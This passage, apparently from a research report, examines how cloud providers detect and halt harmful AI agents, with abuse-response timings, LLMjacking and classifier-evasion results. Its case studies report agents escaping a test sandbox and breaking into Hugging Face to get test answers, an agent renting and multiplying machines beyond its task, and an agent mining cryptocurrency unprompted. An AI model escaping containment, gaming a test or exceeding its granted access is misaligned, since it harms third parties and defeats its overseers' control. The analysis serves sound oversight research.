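The table compares three hypothetical agents. One answers a shop's email, another sends scam emails to strangers through a webmail account, and the third, a noisy one, scans other networks and mines cryptocurrency.

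| Signal | Shop agent | Scam agent | Noisy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Few | Likely, but mostly to the mail company | Likely, to the cloud provider |
| Flow logs | Traffic to a model and a mail service | The same | Thousands of short connections, mining ports |
| Bills | Small and steady | The same | A jump if it launches large machines |
| Memory and disk scans | An ordinary agent program | The same | Known mining software |
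| Sign-up details | Genuine | Possibly false | Possibly false |
| Model developer's view | Messages about orders | Messages written to deceive | Commands to scan and mine |

A cloud provider has a good chance of catching the noisy agent without outside help. It can hardly distinguish the shop agent from the scam agent, because both look like an ordinary web client that connects to a few popular services. If the operator also hosts the model, the provider sees a GPU doing ordinary inference (running a trained model to get answers) in both cases. Unless the sign-up details are false, the provider's records of the two agents could be identical. The agents differ in what they write and how it affects the people who receive it.

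Victims of the scam agent may not help the cloud provider much in detecting it. The emails come from the webmail company's servers, so a recipient who traces one will complain to that company. The cloud provider hears about the complaint only if the webmail company passes on the IP address that logged in to the account.

Reading the customer's code wouldn't always show whether an agent is doing harm either. *The Use and Abuse of AI Cloud Services* (2023), by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes 157 bots for an Iranian messaging app that the firm found on Hugging Face Spaces, a free hosting service. The bots managed group chats, searched channels for keywords and sent mass messages. Some of the code contained links to known phishing sites, but HiddenLayer couldn't establish what most of the bots were for, because the same functions could serve a group's administrator or a spammer. An agent's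 program is even less informative than these crude scripts with fixed functions, because what the agent does depends on instructions that arrive later.

Security testing is even harder to tell apart from harm. A firm hired to test a bank's defences might send an agent to attack the login page, and a thief might do the same with the same software and nearly the same prompts. The difference is that the bank agreed to the firm's attack. Even the model's developer might not be able to tell which attack was authorised, so the provider would have to ask the bank.

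### How much of "Governing Through the Cloud" applies to agents?

Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for using cloud providers to oversee AI, and proposed four roles for them. As a securer, a provider protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it records who used how much computing power, so that investigators can consult the records after an incident. As a verifier, it checks who customers are and whether their workloads match what they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

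They argue that providers can already learn roughly what type of workload a customer is running, and how much computing it has used, without reading the customer's code or data. Computing use is easier to determine. The provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and multiplying those by the chips' speed gives an upper limit on the computation. Customers can't easily falsify this figure, because the provider allocates the chips. For example, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked 2023 US executive order, would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days.

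To identify the type of workload, the provider can look at power draw, how busy the chips are and how the servers communicate. Large training runs keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchange a lot of data between servers but relatively little with the internet. In six interviews, providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services. In laboratory conditions, earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart, but Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

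The proposal is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and so about a few very large customers. It first excludes the vast majority of workloads as too small to matter. That is sensible for finding large training runs, but it also excludes almost every agent. The shop agent and the scam agent might use no GPU on the rented server, and a small open-weight model might need only one.

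Record keeping still helps, because a complaint about a $12 server is much more useful if the provider has recorded who rented it and when. Cutting off an account also works at any scale. Measuring computing power helps with agents in one case, when a customer hosts a model for a large fleet of them, because the number of chips limits how many copies can run and how fast.

Verification as Heim and colleagues describe it is poorly suited to detecting harmful agents. Their closest example to a rogue agent is an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, which they would want an enforcer to disable. They rate shutting off a whole account as highly feasible, but say that a provider cannot currently act against a particular model for behaving dangerously without directly observing the customer's code or data. A provider that gets a complaint about such a system can still suspend the account,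 but it would not have learned from verification that the system was dangerous.

### Newer work on identifying workloads

Researchers have since improved workload classification considerably. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings NVIDIA GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

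The researchers also tried to fool the classifier by disguising training runs. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retrained the classifier after each round. When they tested it on a family left out of its training data, accuracy averaged about 95%, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. In the ordinary tests, about 3% of the runs that weren't training triggered a false alarm. If that rate held in a real data centre, a provider with 10,000 GPUs doing other work would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

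Other researchers measure the hardware from outside, so they don't have to trust software that the operator might have altered. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a classifier that first distinguishes AI workloads from other workloads, then training from inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into a GPU matches the work its operator declared. Such checks are difficult in clouds because clouds have so many customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that apparently separate customers may be one actor who has split up a job.

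All four projects try to detect hidden training, and they treat inference as the harmless alternative. A scam agent that truthfully declares its GPU use as inference would pass all of their checks.

Research on encrypted traffic is closer to what a host would need. A model sends its answer piece by piece, and an agent pauses to use tools, so the sizes and timing of packets form a pattern even when their contents are encrypted. AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), identifies which agent produced a stream of traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that AgentPrint has an F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, of 0.866 out of 1. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends this to groups of cooperating agents and tests whether an observer can infer their task, even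 when only some of the connections are visible. It also warns that earlier laboratory results on encrypted traffic haven't always held up on real networks.

A cloud provider could probably use such methods to find servers that run agents, and perhaps to find other copies of an agent that someone has already complained about. But a task such as "sending email" isn't harmful in itself, so the provider would still need to know what the messages contained and who received them.

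### The privacy objection

This monitoring can expose customers, since even data about traffic and power can reveal trade secrets or personal habits. The AgentPrint paper presents its method as an attack on users' privacy, because an eavesdropper could infer things about people from the agents they use. Governments might also demand whatever data a provider collects. According to Heim and colleagues, the US government used surveillance powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

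Their main reply is that their scheme would cover only a few large companies. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals' data and place fewer limits on information about companies. The scheme would also rely mostly on technical data that providers already hold. Providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. In future, confidential computing might let a customer prove a fact about a workload, such as whether it used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else.

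This is a good reply for companies that rent tens of thousands of chips. It is much weaker for agents, because anyone can run one on a cheap server and the provider cannot know in advance which small customers to watch. Monitoring them all would mean collecting data about a very large number of private individuals, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Heim and colleagues also suggest spot checks for less risky activities, triggered by a report or a suspicious event. To check agents this way without monitoring every customer, a provider could keep basic connection and account records for a limited time and examine one customer's records when a credible complaint arrives. However, somebody usually has to be harmed, and notice it, before the provider looks.

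## How fast are abusive workloads found and shut down?

A harmful agent keeps running until somebody notices the harm, works out whose machine is behind it, decides what to do and does it. The time to halt is the sum of these four delays:

time to halt = noticing + tracing + deciding + acting

Response time is measured from the start of the harmful activity, which may be long before the provider learns of it. Noticing ends when a person or program detects the harm and reports it. Tracing ends when the provider knows which customer and which machine are responsible. Deciding includes any wait in the complaint queue and any time the customer is given to reply. Acting ends when the activity has actually stopped, which can take more than one attempt if the agent's software restarts itself.

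Suppose an agent on a rented AWS server starts guessing passwords on a company's login page at 1 a.m. The company reads its logs at 9 a.m. and complains to AWS, which matches the IP address to a customer by 11 a.m. AWS forwards the complaint to the customer, waits 24 hours without getting a reply, and then takes five minutes to stop the server. By then a little over 34 hours have passed since the agent started, and a faster way to stop the server could have saved at most five minutes.

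The longest delay varies by type of abuse. The last row of the table is a guess because there seems to be no public data on it.

| Kind of abuse | Longest delay | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on a website, once someone has reported it | Deciding | Complaints go unread, or the provider waits for the site's owner to clean up |
| Harmful files in cloud storage | Probably noticing | Few people complain about a file |
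| Use of a cloud key leaked in public code | Deciding and acting | Software spots the leak at once, but the restriction comes hours later or is incomplete |
| Use of AI models with a key stolen some other way | Noticing | Each request looks normal, and the bill comes later |
| An agent harming outsiders from its operator's own account | Probably noticing, then deciding | Victims see only part of the activity, and the provider has to judge a dispute |

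### Complaints about malware

The most detailed public figures on abuse desks date from 2018 and appear in abuse.ch's *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks*. Starting that August, abuse.ch timed how long malware stayed online after a complaint from URLhaus, a project that collects web addresses that spread malware and automatically sends a complaint to the network hosting each one. The average across 38,924 complaints was 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes.

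Speed varied widely between hosts. Of more than 600 providers, 104 averaged under six hours, including 13 that averaged under one hour, while the slowest took almost 20 days. DigitalOcean averaged about three and a half days, the French host OVH just over two, and GoDaddy just over six.

These figures exclude the time taken to notice the abuse, because they are measured from the complaint. Tracing can't have taken long, since a web address leads straight to a server. So most of the three days passed while hosts decided what to do, or because complaints never reached anyone who could decide. Some abuse mailboxes were full or didn't exist. Others were behind spam filters that rejected complaints for containing a malicious link. Some hosts accepted email only from their own customers, or asked abuse.ch's automated system to click on a link to confirm its address.

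The real average was also longer than three days, because abuse.ch could time only the sites that went offline, which left out some that had been up for over three months. In abuse.ch (2019), published the following January, the average had risen to 8 days and 10 hours. DigitalOcean averaged six and a half days, and three large Chinese networks each took more than a month. Part of this increase probably came from slow cases that had finally ended, since the earlier measurement had been running for only about two months.

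These figures are old, and current ones are hard to find. In November 2026 URLhaus's *Statistics* page was offline. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity* ranks hosting networks by the amount of malware found on them. DigitalOcean came third in the last quarter of 2025 with 59,653 records, 18% more than in the previous quarter. But a host can rank high because it responds slowly, has many customers or is often scanned by researchers, so the ranking doesn't show how quickly hosts respond.

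More recent academic work suggests that some abuse lasts much longer than abuse.ch's averages. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked for 13 months how long PDF files that criminals had uploaded to other people's hosting stayed online. Files on object storage, the cloud service that stores customers' files, lasted longest, at six months on average. Removing a single file often achieved little because the criminals kept uploading new ones to the same places. At 1,818 web domains, the uploads continued for the whole 13 months. Perhaps nobody complained about most of these files. If so, nearly all of the six months was the time it took to notice them, which the URLhaus figures leave out.

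*INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domain names, has a better design than either. It measures time from when a harmful address appears on a public blocklist. The researchers check the address after 5, 15 and 30 minutes, after an hour, at growing intervals up to two days, and then every 12 hours for the rest of a month. They send complaints about only some of the domains, so they can compare what happens with and without a complaint. But the study measures how quickly domain registrars act, and a server can keep running after its domain name stops working, while an agent doesn't usually need a domain name at all.

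Some official figures exist in Europe, where the yearly reports that hosts publish under the Digital Services Act can include the median time to act on a complaint. Dataweb Global's *DSA Transparency Report 2024* has a column for it, and Free, a French internet provider, reported a median of 48 hours for 1,334 notices. AWS released its latest edition, the *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), in February. These figures are hard to apply to agents because a host may count removing one illegal page and shutting down a whole server as the same kind of action, and because the time is again measured from a complaint. According to Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026), the company rents out servers, does not monitor what customers put on them, and depends on outsiders to report misuse.

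The kind of hosting also affects how hard the decision is. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview study of hosting companies, points out that a provider keeps more control over a shared web server than over a dedicated machine. Its staff may be able to delete one bad file from a shared server, but if the customer completely controls the machine, they may have to either write to the customer or stop everything on it. Customers have this control over most rented servers that run agents.

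### Leaked cloud keys

Researchers have timed what happens to stolen cloud keys more precisely by leaking their own on purpose. A customer's programs use an access key to log in to the cloud account, so a thief who finds one can launch machines or call AI models at the customer's expense. Developers often publish these keys by accident, mostly in code on GitHub.

Thieves can find and use leaked cloud keys within minutes. Comparitech reported an older test in *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a group using leaked AWS keys to mine cryptocurrency detected and used a new key within five minutes. AWS's quarantine policy for leaked keys got in the group's way, so the researchers removed it to watch what the group would do. The group collected new keys every day, so blocking one key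 didn't stop it. Unit 42 believed the operation had been running for at least two years, even with quarantine in place for other victims.

The best recent test measured how quickly thieves used exposed AWS keys and how quickly AWS responded. Codatus, which is developing a tool that watches code repositories, put a live AWS key in each of 75 throwaway repositories. It then made them public in groups of 15, for between one minute and 12 hours, and reported the results in *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (June 2026). The earliest outside use came after six minutes, and most first visits came around the eighth minute. AWS attached its quarantine policy between 4.5 and 9 hours after exposure.

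According to Codatus, GitHub's scanner reported each key to AWS the moment the repository became public, and AWS eventually quarantined even the keys that were visible for just one minute. AWS didn't have to trace the keys, since each belongs to a known account. Several hours therefore passed between the alert and the restriction, even though software makes that decision. The reason isn't clear, but AWS may process such alerts in batches, or it may apply the restriction sooner when a key shows signs of real misuse.

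In this test, thieves had at least four hours to exploit the keys, but nearly all of the 139 uses by outsiders only checked that a key still worked. One visitor listed the machines and databases in the account, but nobody launched anything. Exploiting a key is a separate step from finding it. It may happen days later, or a different criminal may buy the key and do it.

Quarantining a key also isn't the same as halting an agent. According to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, the cloud economist Corey Quinn went through the quarantine policy line by line and concluded that a quarantined key can still be used to take on other roles in the account, run commands on machines that are already running, and switch off the log that records all this. Quinn's conclusion comes from reading the published policy, not from a demonstrated attack. If it's right, an agent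 with a quarantined key could keep using the victim's existing servers.

After quarantine, AWS waits for the owner to delete the key, which can take years. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% of 10,616 keys leaked over the previous four years still worked when retested on 10 August 2026. The median working key was five years old. The sample probably omits keys that owners deleted within hours, so the share for all leaked keys would be lower. The security company MIND noted that the same research found 929 users whom AWS had already quarantined but whose keys could still be used to log in. When keys belonging to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, turned up in a public repository in 2026, the repository was quickly taken down, but the keys worked for another 48 hours, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious AI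 skills, compromised npm packages, and 100+ intentionally vulnerable AWS environments*.

### LLMjacking

LLMjacking is the use of stolen cloud or model credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Of these abuses, it is the most similar to a harmful agent, partly because stolen model access is often used to run agents.

In 2024 the security firm Permiso leaked an AWS key on GitHub and turned on logging so that it could read the prompts thieves sent to the models. Within minutes, an AI sex-chat service was using the key. Over two days the service made more than 75,000 successful calls to models on Bedrock, costing Permiso $3,500 (Krebs on Security, 2024).

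AWS noticed the leak quickly and warned Permiso several times. Permiso deliberately did nothing, and AWS later complained, fairly, that the researchers had ignored basic security practice. A real customer might have deleted the key after the first warning, or might not have seen it in time. AWS also restricted the key automatically, but those restrictions had been written for an older kind of theft. At that time they stopped the key from launching machines but not from calling models, so the calls continued until AWS restricted the account further. Within days AWS had added Bedrock to its quarantine policy.

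Two years later, the losses were far larger than the roughly $1,750 a day that thieves had cost Permiso. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on cases that its incident-response business, Mandiant, handled that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster (2026) quotes the report's main figures in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total before anyone revoked the access.

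The thieves also work faster. In one of Google's cases, they made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). That is over 17 calls a second, compared with about one every two seconds in Permiso's test. A resale trade is behind this. Operators pool stolen keys and sell access to the models. One such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a victim company paid almost $1 million.

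Google contrasts this with cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, where costs build up gradually. A miner has to launch machines, and each one takes time to start and leaves a trace. Someone with a working model key doesn't need to launch any, because the model company or cloud has already built the capacity and will serve as many requests as the account's limits allow.

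### Who noticed the theft?

In most of the published cases, the victim discovered the abuse from a bill. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) begins with a software architect who opened a bill in April and found $25,000 of unauthorised use. KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that normally paid Google Cloud $180 a month and was charged over $82,000 in 48 hours. The small agency with the $14,000 bill for Claude models also learned of the theft from its card.

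One group in Google's report tested the keys it had collected by asking each model for a single token, the smallest piece of text a model can produce, and the victim's security software missed these tests, according to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026). In several cases, the thieves switched on an AI service that the victim had never used and so wasn't monitoring. Google now advises customers to treat such an activation as a critical security incident. This seems right, because the activation happens once, at the start, and leaves a record before any large bill exists.

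Thieves can also delay detection. In its work on similar thefts in 2026, Unit 42 found that thieves with the right permissions can remove spending limits and turn off usage alerts and logs. In cases it handled, criminals were using stolen keys in a resale service within minutes, and the charges approached $1 million before anyone contained them. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one of Google's cases, in which the thief kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits while watching the cloud's billing page to see how much the victim owed.

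A call to a model with a stolen but valid key looks the same as one from the customer. Only the pattern of calls is unusual, such as a sudden jump in volume, an unfamiliar region or a model the customer has never used. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling, an automatic limit on how fast an account may send requests, held back the rest.

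Throttling was by far the fastest intervention in any of these cases, and it worked without anyone noticing a theft or deciding to act. It doesn't end the activity, and a patient thief can stay under the limit. But because it caps what an account can do per minute, it reduces the damage during all four delays.

Stolen access matters for halting agents because an agent can run on one company's machine and use a model that a theft victim pays for. According to TechRadar, one intruder in Google's report set up agents inside victims' accounts and installed a backdoor that got its commands from a model and ran them immediately. Revoking the stolen key would cut such an agent off from its model, at least until its operator buys another key.

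When thieves use an open-weight model that a customer runs on rented GPUs, the theft may never show up on a bill, because the customer pays by the hour whether the chips are busy or idle. The customer might notice only that the model had become slow. Thieves look for unprotected model endpoints. Researchers at Pillar Security set up decoys and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026).

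### What a delay costs

A thief who runs up charges at a steady $100,000 a day, a level some of Google's victims exceeded, adds about $694 to the bill every ten minutes ($100,000 / 144 ten-minute periods).

| Time to halt | How it might come about | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | An alert on unusual account activity triggers an automatic block | $694 |
| 1 day | The owner sees the first charges in delayed billing data and revokes the key at once | $100,000 |
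| 4 days | The first charges take a day to appear, and an abuse desk then takes the three days that URLhaus measured in 2018 | $400,000 |

The middle row depends on the day-long lag in AWS's cost data, which AWS's budget tool also uses, as InfoQ points out. The thief in this example reaches a $1,000 cap in the first 14 minutes, but the tool may not register this for another day, by which time the loss is about $101,000. Lowering the cap to $100 would hardly change the result. An alert on the much faster activity log could reduce the loss to the figure in the first row, provided that software is allowed to block the key without waiting for a person.

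The steady rate is a simplification, because real thefts come in bursts and rate limits or prepaid balances may end one early. At $100,000 a day, it would take ten days to reach the $1 million that Google reported, so those thefts either lasted a long time or were much faster on some days.

The harm an agent does often doesn't grow steadily either. If an agent breaks into a mail server and copies everything on it within 20 minutes, cutting the time to halt from four days to one wouldn't help the mail's owner, although it might protect the agent's next target. An agent that sends scam emails all day is more like the thief in the table, because it reaches new victims every hour. To limit fast, one-off harms, a provider would have to act within minutes, and of the measures described here only automatic ones are that quick.

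### How far these figures apply to agents

As of December 2026, no public dataset appears to show how long harmful agents run on rented machines before somebody stops them. Providers must have many of the records, since they know when each complaint arrived and when they suspended the account. They don't publish these records by type of workload, and they often wouldn't know that an agent was involved. The best substitutes are the figures for malware, cryptocurrency mining and stolen keys, which could overstate or understate how long it takes to stop agents.

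Providers might well stop an agent faster than they remove malware. Much of the malware that URLhaus tracked was on hacked websites whose owners had done nothing wrong, so hosts had good reasons not to shut the sites down. An agent's operator has usually rented the machine to run the agent, so shutting it down may disrupt less legitimate business. An intrusion in progress is also more urgent than a file that somebody might download. Automation has improved too since 2018, when abuse.ch was sending reports to full mailboxes.

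I think there are stronger reasons to expect agents to take longer to find and shut down. Abuse desk staff can check a malware complaint by opening the link. A complaint about an agent describes something that has already happened, often in a few lines of a stranger's log, and the customer may have an explanation. Mining is also unusually easy to detect, and the leaked-key tests put the keys where GitHub's scanner looks for them.

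How quickly a workload is shut down also depends on who pays for it. A victim of LLMjacking wants to stop the charges and can delete the stolen key. When an agent runs on its operator's own account, the operator expects the charges and may be pleased with the results. The people the agent harms can't see the account or delete its keys, so they rely on complaints, the slowest route anyone has measured.

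Researchers could measure directly how fast providers find and stop abusive agents. They could rent servers from a dozen providers, run agents that attack only the researchers' other servers, report half of the agents to the providers, and check every few minutes which were still running, much as *INFERMAL* does with domain names. They would need the providers' permission, but staff who know about a test may react faster than usual. Managers would therefore have to agree to the test without telling their abuse desks. So far, the evidence on agents themselves consists of a few incidents with published timelines.

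## What happened when agents caused trouble from rented machines?

Published accounts of three cases show some of what the host did. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In May 2026, an agent with access to an AWS account ran up a large bill while scanning a hobbyist network. An agent in training on Alibaba Cloud mined cryptocurrency without being asked to. No host in these cases is known to have stopped the agent on its own initiative.

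### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Many copies of the models ran as separate agents, and some got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

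According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in the company's research environment. Their outside base was an unprotected application that a Modal customer had put online, which they used almost as if they had rented it. They also kept files in someone's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and passed commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face.

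Several companies could therefore have interfered, but only OpenAI was in a position to stop the agents themselves. Modal or its customer could have closed the application, the storage service could have blocked the account, and Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems.

The timeline below combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The time of the first command run with full control of the sandbox comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. These sources should be fairly reliable on the basic facts. breached.company (2026) counted four published investigations whose forensic findings support each other, including one by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that worked on site and took no payment.

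| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in OpenAI's tests reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 9 July, 04:01 UTC | First recovered command with full control of the sandbox on Modal |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action; Hugging Face cuts off access that day |
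| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect the two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

### What Modal did

The agents used the base for about four days and ten hours, from their first command with full control to the last action in the recovered logs. They may have used it for longer, because Hugging Face recovered only some of their logs from the sandbox.

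For roughly the first two days, the agents had a base but had not yet entered Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 3,779 recovered actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, together 28% of the total of 17,613. An animated replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) shows the attack starting out contained to a third-party sandbox. Hugging Face had little to complain about at that stage, so stopping the agents early would have been up to someone at OpenAI, Modal or Modal's customer.

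No public account seems to report that Modal detected the activity or stopped it. In its statement, Modal says that its own security didn't fail, and that the agents' code ran inside the customer's own container, within the normal isolation, and affected no other customer. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the same in Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), and OpenAI's report agrees. According to Moyo (2026), in *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*, Modal issued the statement after Hugging Face published its technical timeline, which was two weeks after the agents lost their access. In the statement, Modal doesn't give the date when it learned of the intrusion or say who closed the application.

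Modal quite possibly had nothing obvious to notice. The customer had built the application to run strangers' code, so it was normal for a stranger's code to be running in it. The 3,779 actions on the first day averaged about one every 20 seconds, which is not much for a service that sells sandboxes for software to use. Modal could have looked at where the sandbox was sending data, but a sandbox for an ordinary coding agent also contacts many outside sites.

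The logs that the agents left on the sandbox were the main evidence. Hugging Face retrieved them during what it calls a "counter-intervention" and used them to reconstruct the agents' commands. In its summary, Hugging Face doesn't explain how it got the logs or whether Modal helped. If Modal had deleted the sandbox at the first sign of trouble, Hugging Face might never have gotten them.

Closing the sandbox would have removed the agents' base but left the agents running at OpenAI. They also had other ways to reach Hugging Face. On 12 July, one agent used the Modal sandbox to download a 731 MB file of test material from a Hugging Face user's account. That evening, an agent downloaded the same file through a service inside OpenAI's research environment. Losing the sandbox would still have slowed the agents down, and perhaps deleted some of the data they had stored there, but it's hard to say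 how much.

The storage service's role is also unclear. The agents used the account there from 9 to 13 July, and some of their files were still publicly available when OpenAI began removing them about a week later. OpenAI doesn't report any earlier action by the service.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled credentials and reported the case to law enforcement.

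By then the agents had been in Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, including a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

Hugging Face had now protected itself but still didn't know who was running the agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert about what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI saw no connection to Hugging Face at first.

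The two companies made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion into its own systems. It told OpenAI that its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed this exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

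It therefore took eleven days from the first recovered action to find the operator, including a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Modal's customer records wouldn't have sped up the search, because they would have led to the owner of the exposed application, who was another victim. Modal's connection logs might have helped, if it kept them, because some of the addresses that contacted the application may have belonged to OpenAI.

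OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the tests. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in the same kind of test probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the person on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took that service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed the tests on 7 July. The delay came from the decision about whether to halt, because OpenAI had already noticed the problem and traced it to a test.

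OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after the alert of 19 July and blocked new ones on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the research model or its close relatives. On 25 July, OpenAI ended training of the model. On 29 July, it found one more version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI controlled every machine involved and was looking for these models, but it still took six days after the staff report to find the last one. An outside provider with less information could easily miss one.

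### The DN42 scan, May 2026

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing, and most computers on it are small virtual servers (InfoQ, 2026). The operator had given the agent a deadline for the scan and full access to an AWS account. The agent rented five large machines and kept duplicating them, which gave it far more computing capacity than the job needed.

The first-hand account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian. People on DN42 noticed the agent early because it tried to join the network to scan it. They chatted with it, teased it, and tried "tarpits" on it, which are traps meant to waste an AI model's time. None of this gave them control over the machines at AWS. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours.

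The $6,531.30 bill averaged about $272 an hour over the day. AWS reportedly later reduced it to $1,894, which is still a lot of money for a scan of a hobby network.

AWS isn't known to have flagged the agent or tried to stop it before charging the operator's card. An ordinary spending alert might not have arrived in time, because AWS's billing data lags.

AWS had most of the information it needed to act sooner. It knew who the customer was and had a record of each launch. But it couldn't tell that the customer didn't want the machines, because the agent used valid credentials with full permissions and AWS routinely rents out large machines. Suspending the account without asking would have been wrong if the scan had been a genuine research project.

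It would probably have been better to hold the unusual launches until a person confirmed them. The request would have to go somewhere the agent couldn't answer it, such as the operator's phone. The operator would presumably have refused to pay a few hundred dollars an hour, and the agent would have had to use smaller machines.

Stopping the rented machines might not have stopped the agent. If the agent program ran on the operator's own computer, the agent would have kept its access to the AWS account and could have rented replacements. In that case, AWS would also have had to block the credentials, while the operator could have just switched off the program.

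### Mining during the training of ROME

ROME is the only one of the three cases in which a host's security system is known to have raised an alert. A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME as a model for agents. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. During these attempts, the agent could run code on the team's training servers.

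Press reports said that cloud security alerts had exposed unauthorised cryptocurrency mining by the agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, broadly confirms this. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like mining. The team met urgently to respond.

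At first the team suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network rule. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. Its tasks neither included mining nor required it. In the paper, the team explained the behaviour as a side effect of the training.

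The firewall's alerts showed which servers were breaking the rules and when, but not that an agent was the cause. Only the ROME team could establish that, because it had records of what the agent was doing at each moment. A host that sends its customer precise times can therefore be very useful even if it can't work out what happened. This depends on the customer keeping good logs and wanting to find the cause, as the ROME team did, so it wouldn't work with an operator who runs a mining agent on purpose.

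The agent's mining was also fairly easy for a firewall to detect. The bill would probably have been less useful for detecting it, because the team was already paying for the graphics processors. The agent diverted some of them from training to mining, so the provider might have seen the same number of busy chips as before.

Alibaba Cloud could presumably have ended the mining by shutting down the servers, but that would have interrupted the whole training run. The team's own management software can instead stop a single sandbox or save its contents for later study.

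The paper doesn't report how long the mining lasted, when it stopped for good, how much the agent earned, or whether the firewall blocked any of the traffic. The violations recurred after the first alert. Afterwards, the team wrote extra training data to teach the model to avoid such behaviour. This training might prevent mining in future runs, but a cloud provider couldn't have done it for the team.

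### What the cases have in common

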